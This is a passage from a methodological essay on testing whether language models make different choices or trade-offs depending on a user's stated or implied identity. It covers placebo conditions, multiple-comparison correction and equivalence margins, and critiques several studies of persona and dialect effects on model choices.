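The experiment needs placebo conditions, which change the prompt in ways that should not affect the choice. Rewording alone can change both the scale and the trade-off, so comparing a prompt that includes "the user is a woman" with one that doesn't describe the user cannot show whether the assistant reacted to the user's gender or to the extra sentence. Some placebos can paraphrase the instructions, and others can add irrelevant facts, such as "the user's booking number ends in 7". "The user has a dog" is not a suitable placebo, because it may reasonably affect the choice of hotel.

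*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) has a design worth copying. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers generated matched conversations of five exchanges. In one version, the user's messages contained hints of identity, such as hobbies, food or cultural references. A second version replaced these hints with neutral remarks, and a third stated the identity outright. The neutral version separates the effect of the hints from the effect of a longer conversation.

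Placebos also provide a simple test. Suppose the researcher runs 19 placebo sentences of similar length and form, and the identity sentence changes the trade-off ratio more than any of them. If the identity sentence were just another irrelevant sentence, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. A single placebo isn't enough for this test because it doesn't show how much the effects of irrelevant sentences vary.

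The user's identity also needs several wordings. A thousand menus can measure the effect of one sentence precisely, but they cannot show whether another sentence about the same kind of user would have that effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used five names and five phrasings for its name conditions. On one health question, Gemma 3 27B answered yes when the prompt contained no information about the user. It answered no when the user's own message stated a gender, whether female, non-binary or male. A researcher who compared only the female version with the one without a description would have wrongly reported a gender effect.

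### Correct for many users and set a margin

Studies of this kind often compare many groups. If ten users are each compared with a reference user at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less, even when the tests are not independent. The researcher sorts the ten p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.02, only the first passes, because 0.006 is above 0.0056. Without the correction, the researcher would have reported three differences.

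Even with this correction, the test result depends on sample size. A difference of 10 cents a point can be highly significant in a large experiment, and a small experiment can miss a difference of a dollar a point.

An equivalence margin deals with both cases. Before collecting data, the researcher decides how large a difference in the trade-off ratio would be too small to matter, say 50 cents a point on a value of 5 dollars. The researcher can claim that two users receive practically the same trade-off only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. (This is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level each, that the difference is above 50 cents and that it is below −50 cents.)

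With 1,000 independent choices for each of the two original menus, the estimated difference between A and B is zero, with a 90% interval of 71 cents either way. The interval extends beyond the margin, so the researcher can't conclude that the trade-offs are equivalent, even though the estimates match exactly. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about six times as much independent data. A difference of 10 cents with a standard error of 3 cents is statistically significant, but the researcher can still call the trade-offs practically equal because the interval, from 5 to 15 cents, is within the margin.

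The margin should reflect how large a difference must be to matter to the user. If it were set at the size of the placebo effects, a model that reacts strongly to irrelevant wording would get a wider margin and pass more easily. Placebos help to decide whether the identity caused a difference.

### Stated and implied identity

Users seldom tell a travel assistant their race or gender, but it may infer them from a name, a dialect or earlier conversations. Researchers have often used only one of these cues and treated the result as the model's reaction to the group.

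In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two open-weight models completed 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive") or wrote the request in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse or evade the request when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. The difference almost disappeared when the user wrote in dialect instead of stating an identity. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety filters that react to explicit words.

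Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for much of the effect. Nearly 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. There were 630 evasions when the profile stated that the user was Black, 116 when the prompt was in African American English, and 95 when it was in plain English with no profile. Among the dialects, only Singlish, with 16, had fewer evasions than plain English. The dialect prompts also left out the sentence about the user's gender and job, so the fall from 630 to 116 may have come largely from removing that sentence. A profile that gave only the job would have served as a placebo.

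The same problem would arise in a hotel experiment, even though it measures trade-offs rather than refusals, because dialect changes the wording of the request and may therefore change the scale or the position bias. A fair comparison needs a version in informal standard English and should combine each style of writing with each stated profile, including one that does not mention race.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared cues on a much larger scale, with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. For each prompt, they measured how much the answer changed when a cue was added. With the same type of cue, the changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. For users of the same race, the changes from different types of cue correlated at only about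 0.66, and dialect matched the other types least. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

The correlation of 0.98 shows that most of the reaction to a cue had little to do with the race it signalled. The models may still have treated the two races differently, because a correlation does not reflect the average size of the shifts. One group could receive systematically lower salary advice without changing the correlation. Weeber and colleagues found closer agreement between cues overall, but the choice of cue still changed which groups appeared to receive different answers, and explicit statements produced larger differences than implicit ones.

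Each type of cue should count as a separate user condition, and the researcher should compare groups within one type, such as users who say they are women with users who say they are men, or speakers of one dialect with speakers of another. Conversation histories also differ in topic, and a chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power gives the model information about the user besides race or gender. The researcher should therefore use many histories for each group and resample histories as well as menus.

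### Which claim each result permits

The claims below assume that every user gets the same menus, each shown in both orders, that each user has a separate position constant, and that the standard errors allow for dependence between answers. "Margin" means the equivalence margin on the trade-off ratio.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the difference in ratios lies outside the margin, the difference exceeds the placebo effects, and it recurs with several types of cue | The assistant makes a materially different trade-off for this group, however the prompt signals it |
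| The same, but with only one type of cue | The assistant makes a different trade-off in response to that cue, and its reaction to the group in general remains unknown |
| The difference in ratios is significant, but no larger than the placebo effects | Wording affects the trade-off, and nothing ties the difference to the user's identity |
| The difference in ratios is significant, but its 90% interval lies within the margin | The trade-offs differ by too little to matter |
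| The ratios are equivalent and the scales differ | The trade-off is practically the same, but the measured attributes explain the choices less well for one user |
| The ratios are equivalent and only the position constants differ | The order of the options matters more for one user, with no material difference in the measured trade-off |
| Equal tastes are not rejected, but the interval extends beyond the margin | The experiment was too small to show either a difference or equivalence |
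| Choices are perfectly separated and the switching ranges do not overlap, across several pairs of options | The trade-offs differ, but the scales cannot be compared |
| One user receives more refusals or unusable answers | Access to the assistant differs, and any comparison of trade-offs covers only the menus it answered for both users |

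## What have studies of people and of language models found?

Researchers who compare the preferences of different groups of people seldom check whether unequal noise could explain the difference, and those who do often find it. Studies of language models show that a description of the user can greatly change a model's choices. But the largest shifts come from descriptions that state what the user wants, so these shifts are weak evidence about how a model treats users who differ only in who they are.

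### Health surveys

*Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass and colleagues, 2018) is a review of the choice experiments on health care published between 1990 and February 2016. It covers 626 experiments, of which 278 compared groups. The researchers had planned the comparison in 199 of these and identified the groups during the analysis in the other 79. Only 49 of the 278 discussed scale. Eighteen used a formal method to account for differences in scale between groups, and two more did so for groups identified during the analysis.

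Of the 20 studies that tested for unequal scale, 13 (65%) found it. With so few studies, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Researchers are more likely to run such a test when they suspect a difference, so 65% may be too high for health surveys in general. Even half that share would cast doubt on many of the remaining 258 comparisons, except those that used only trade-off ratios.

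The methods also varied in strength. Six studies used a heteroskedastic logit and four used the Swait–Louviere test. Five used the generalised logit, but Hess and Rose dispute that it can separate noise from taste. Five used plots of coefficients, which help with diagnosis but are not tests.

*Taste or Scale?*, the simulation of patients and caregivers with equal tastes and unequal noise, appeared in *Medical Decision Making* in June 2026 and argues for routine testing. The difference in noise also made the models fit patients better than caregivers. McFadden's R², which is 0 if the attributes explain nothing and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty, was 0.265 for patients and 0.128 for caregivers.

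The article then used 40,000 simulated draws of the coefficients to compare what the two groups would pay. It presents this combination of methods as new, although Ohdoko had compared the same two kinds of test in 2008. Patients' estimated value was 8,047 dollars lower than caregivers' for an extra month of life (p = 0.054) and 28,054 dollars lower for a ten-percentage-point increase in survival (p = 0.31).

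The gap for survival is larger than the highest price in the survey, where treatments cost between 5,000 and 20,000 Canadian dollars. The article still calls this gap and the others negligible and treats them as further evidence of equal preferences. The true gap is zero, but a researcher who did not know this could only have concluded that the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the groups agreed.

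### A student and a business traveller

Reusens and colleagues measured trade-offs directly, using room attributes from a survey of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, the contents of the free minibar, the loan of a smartphone, whether the guest could cancel for a refund, and price. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. The possible combinations gave 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 menus.

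Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choices at temperature zero. The researchers left out the GPT-5 family because those models do not support that setting. The prompt either gave no information about the user or described one of two personas. One was a business traveller whose company pays for everything and who wants the stay "to be as comfortable as possible". The other was a student travelling the world on as small a budget as possible.

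The personas changed almost every willingness-to-pay value for Llama by a large factor. The second column comes from the same menus with the two rooms in the opposite order and no persona. All amounts are in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Feature | No persona | No persona, rooms swapped | Student | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 193 | −22 | 800 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 28 | −8 | 41 |
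| Club access | 1,874 | 1,529 | −190 | 9,746 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 517 | 19 | 1,993 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 1,259 | 237 | 4,604 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 1,234 | 414 | 3,604 |

GPT-4o's value for club access was 1,349 with no persona, 160 for the student and 12,730 for the business traveller. Gemini's rose from 849 with no persona to 92,562 for the business traveller. For the student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Price predicted those choices perfectly, so the logit model had no finite estimates.

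### Whether noise could explain the shifts

The results without a persona clearly show how raw coefficients can mislead. With every attribute measured in its own standard deviations, Gemini's coefficient on club access is 9.94, about five times Llama's 1.94. But Gemini's price coefficient is eleven times Llama's, so its choices imply a willingness to pay for the club that is less than half of Llama's. The logit formula fits Gemini's choices much better, with an R² of 0.92 compared with 0.63 for Llama, and a better fit means larger coefficients.

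Swapping the order of the rooms changed Gemini's coefficients almost as a change in noise would. Six of the seven fell to between 0.69 and 0.81 of their former size, and the seventh, on the smartphone, rose. The user was the same in both runs, so even the order of the options can produce what looks like a difference in scale.

A change in scale alone cannot explain the personas' effects, because scale cancels out of willingness to pay. A lower weight on price alone cannot explain them either, because it would multiply all of a model's willingness-to-pay values by the same number. But with the business traveller persona, Llama's values are 1.6 to 6.1 times those without a persona, depending on the feature.

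In the survey of hotel guests, business guests would pay about 25% more than leisure guests for each of the six features. A gap this uniform probably means that the survey's statistical model allowed only the weight on price to differ between the two groups. If so, the survey cannot show whether business guests care more than leisure guests about the club relative to the view, and it is a poor benchmark for that part of the language models' behaviour.

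The exact amounts for the business traveller are unreliable. Prices within a menu never differed by more than HK$1,600, so no choice could show directly whether Llama would pay HK$9,746 for the club, let alone whether Gemini would pay HK$92,562. Amounts this large suggest that price hardly affected the choices. Willingness to pay is a ratio with the price coefficient as its denominator, so it becomes unstable when that coefficient is close to zero. This explanation is an inference, because Reusens and colleagues report neither the price coefficients under the personas nor intervals for willingness to pay. However, Gemini's price coefficient became positive when they added three expensive past choices to the business persona, which supports the explanation.

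For the student, price mattered so much that the other features had little chance to affect the choice. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheapest option in more than 95% of the menus, so each model chose a more expensive option in fewer than 12 menus. Llama's value of −190 for the club is less than half the smallest price gap in magnitude. Its coefficient on club access was still significant at the 1% level, so Llama may really have avoided the club for the student, perhaps because it treated the club as a luxury. The coefficient on the view was also negative but not significant.

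Gemini's choices for the student may contain more information than their perfect separation suggests. With random pairing, about 48 of the 240 menus should offer two rooms at the same price. Price could not determine Gemini's choices in those menus, so those choices could show how it weighed the other features against one another.

### Comparing features without using price

Dividing one feature's value by another's removes the unstable price coefficient. We can use the published values to calculate how much club access is worth relative to a refundable booking.

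| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| No persona, rooms swapped | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Student | −0.5 | 0.4 | no estimate |
| Business traveller | 2.7 | 11.9 | 8.0 |

Swapping the rooms hardly changed the ratio, but the business persona multiplied it by between 2 and 6, and it moved in the same direction in all three models. This direction fits the personas, because the club adds comfort while a refundable booking protects the user's money. Neither noise nor price sensitivity alone would have changed the ratio, so this is the study's best evidence that the personas changed how the models weighed the features against each other. Without intervals, however, it is not a formal test.

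The evidence is weaker for the other features. GPT-4o's value for a harbour view rose from 116 with no persona to 304 for the business traveller, but it rose to 365 when the researchers merely swapped the rooms. Paraphrasing the room descriptions also changed the estimates, least for Gemini and most for Llama, whose values for some features became negative.

The amount of detail in a description also mattered. The club's description was the longest of any feature and covered its breakfast and evening cocktails. When the prompt mentioned club access without these details, Llama's value for it fell from 1,874 to 864. A longer description of the harbour view, with famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. Some increase is reasonable because the longer text describes a better view, but a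 hotel's wording can change an assistant's apparent trade-offs about as much as some facts about the user can.

The researchers sometimes replaced the persona with the user's past choices, which also affected the models. When a model saw three earlier menus in which the user had always picked the more expensive room, the value it placed on club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.1 for Gemini. Three choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the models' values, but a single such choice, which the researchers had designed to be clear, raised nearly all of GPT-4o's values.

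Llama's value for the harbour view was 582 with the student persona and three cheap choices combined, compared with −22 for the student persona alone and 511 with no information about the user. More evidence of a tight budget should not make the view more valuable, so the estimates for individual features under this persona are unreliable.

Both personas state what matters to the user, so the shifts also don't show that the models treat people unequally. To find out whether the word "student" has an effect of its own, the researchers would need one prompt that mentions only that the user is a student and another that mentions only the budget.

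### Estimating preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated both trade-offs and consistency. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games with a scripted partner. In each round, a model decided how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common project or how heavily to draw on a shared resource. Its decision affected its own earnings, the partner's earnings and an environmental outcome.

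The utility function, with its taste parameters written as $\beta$, is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\beta_m\left[(1-a)X + aY\right] - \beta_q|X-Y| + \beta_e E\right\}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the earnings of the model and its partner, $E$ is the environmental outcome, and $a$ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. A positive $\beta_q$ means the model's choices favour more equal earnings. A separate parameter, the decision precision, corresponds to the scale $\lambda$. The behavioural model also allows for random lapses, a habit of repeating the previous action, and a failure to plan ahead.

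The 24 personas covered combinations of these concerns. One told the model to care only about its own earnings, another only about the environment, and another about both. Abels and colleagues ran 1,400 games for each combination of model, persona and type of game, though they had to discard some answers. In 100 of the 500 scenarios they repeated the game ten times, which helped them tell a strange preference from an occasional random answer.

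Whether decision precision differed between personas remains open. Abels and colleagues fitted it separately for each persona but did not report the values. Even those values would need careful reading, because the taste parameters and the precision appear only as products. To separate them, the researchers require

$$\beta_m + |\beta_q| + \beta_e = 1$$

Every persona therefore has the same total weight to divide among money, equality and the environment. Suppose that one persona cares only about its own earnings, so $\beta_m = 1$, and another cares equally about its earnings and the environment, so $\beta_m = 0.5$. With a precision of 20, one more token for the model adds 2 to the log-odds of a choice for the first persona and 1 for the second. If the token adds 2 for both, the second persona will have a precision of 40 and look twice as precise, even though both personas respond equally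 strongly to money. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

One of their comparisons resembles stage one of the Swait–Louviere test. They fixed the preferences at the values that each persona's instructions implied, let precision and the other sources of error vary, and predicted choices in new scenarios. The model that also estimated preferences predicted better on all six measures in all three games. Errors of the kinds they modelled therefore could not account for all of the gap between the instructions and the choices. (The comparison holds each persona to its own instructions, whereas a pooling test would hold different personas to the same tastes.)

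The personas changed the estimated preferences. Personas that the researchers meant to put no weight on the partner's earnings had an average share $a$ of 0.05, and those meant to put all their weight there averaged 0.93. Finer distinctions largely disappeared. The average estimate was 0.47 when the intended weight on money was one third, and 0.48 when it was one half.

The estimated weights also depended on the type of game. The persona that cared only about the environment should have had a weight of 1 on the environment. Its estimated weight averaged 0.98 in a game about averting a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. Differences between users in a hotel experiment may therefore not hold for flights or insurance.

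The personas described the model's own values, in sentences that began "You care", rather than a user's values. The results therefore show how far a model follows an instruction about what to value, not whether it infers values from a user's identity. Each persona also had only one wording.

### Shopping agents and choice rates

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured the choice rates of 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, shopping in a simulated online store. Each model could open the pages of two similar products and had to put one in the basket. The researchers altered some pages, for instance by adding that the product was a best seller. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

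A lower price changed people's chance of choosing a product by 9.4 percentage points, and a higher rating changed it by 5. The effects on the agents were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more strongly biased than people.

But less noise would also produce larger effects. If two products differ only in price, an effect of 9.4 points means people choose the cheaper one 54.7% of the time. An agent with the same taste for low prices and ten times the scale would choose it 87% of the time, an effect of 74 points. The human figures also average over 30 people with different tastes, which shrinks the measured effects as extra noise would. An agent's larger response to price therefore doesn't show that it gives price more weight relative to ratings than people do.

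Cherep and colleagues also ran six of the models with short user profiles about price ("The user is on a tight budget"), ratings or expert advice. Each kind of profile had one version meant to strengthen the agent's response and another meant to weaken it. Like the personas in the hotel study, these profiles state preferences.

Percentage points are a poor measure for such a comparison, because a change in scale can strengthen one effect and weaken another. Suppose that being cheaper adds 1 to the difference in utility, being better rated adds 0.5, and the cheaper product is the better rated one half the time. At a scale of 1, price has an effect of 44 points and rating an effect of 20. At a scale of 4, the effects are 88 and 12. Price counts twice as much as rating at both scales, but an analyst might conclude that the agent cares more about price and less about ratings at the higher scale.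 The effects change because the agent follows price more reliably at that scale, so ratings alter fewer of its choices.

### Answers that depend on how a user writes

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's identity affects a model's answers when the question does not state it. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a data set that records each person's gender, ethnicity and age. They placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether the user should see a doctor about a symptom or what starting salary to ask for. The questions gave all the relevant facts, so the answers should not have depended on who the user was.

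For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. In some subject areas, the answers for Black and White users differed significantly on more than half of the questions, as did the answers for women and men. Chance would produce significant differences on only 5% of questions. The models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and higher salaries to women than to men.

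These differences are in answers rather than trade-offs, because the questions offer no options that differ in several attributes. The share of questions with a significant difference also depends on the number of conversations. It was only about 10% to 20% for non-binary users, perhaps partly because they wrote few conversations. The average differences in the yes-or-no answers were small. The plots by ethnicity and gender use scales that extend to only about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%.

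For the medical and legal topics, the researchers chose the questions each model was most uncertain about, so the results may overstate how often a user's identity would change the answer to an ordinary question.

Some of the differences could also come from how consistently the model answers. If one group's conversations made a model less decisive, "yes" would become less likely on questions that it usually answers with "yes" and more likely on the rest. Many questions would then show a difference without an overall shift towards either answer. To check this, a researcher could plot each question's log-odds of "yes" for that group against its log-odds for the other. Lower consistency would put the points on a line through the origin with a slope below 1, while a general lean towards "yes" would shift the line upwards.

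The conversations also differ in topic and include the chatbots' replies, so the study measures the effect of a whole conversation history, not just writing style.

### Data that could support a pooling test

Neither Reusens and colleagues nor Abels and colleagues ran a scale-adjusted pooling test across user conditions, though both studies have much of what the test requires. The hotel study used the same menus with and without a persona, and its code has been released. If the test compared the business-traveller persona with the no-persona condition, using seven attributes and a separate position constant for each condition, stage one would have six degrees of freedom and a threshold of 12.59.

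A rejection would only confirm that the model responded to an explicit request. A more useful test would replace the personas with sentences about gender or age and include placebo sentences. It would also need many more than 240 menus, because swapping the rooms tripled GPT-4o's value for a view.

The study by Baig and colleagues is another candidate, with three types of traveller and thousands of hotel menus. Its travellers also state preferences, but the design would work equally well if they stated identities instead. The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues vary price and rating, and the software is open, but each set of trials uses only 50 pairs of products. That is barely enough to calculate standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same pair.

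The simplest step for Abels and colleagues would be to publish the fitted precision for each persona. They also gave the language models the same 220 menus for every persona, outside the games, and a pooled model could use those choices directly.

The hotel studies lack a way to imply a user's identity without a sentence about budget or comfort. A researcher could provide one by placing the conversations that Kearney and colleagues used before a set of hotel menus. The researcher would have to match the groups on topic and keep each person's conversations together when resampling.
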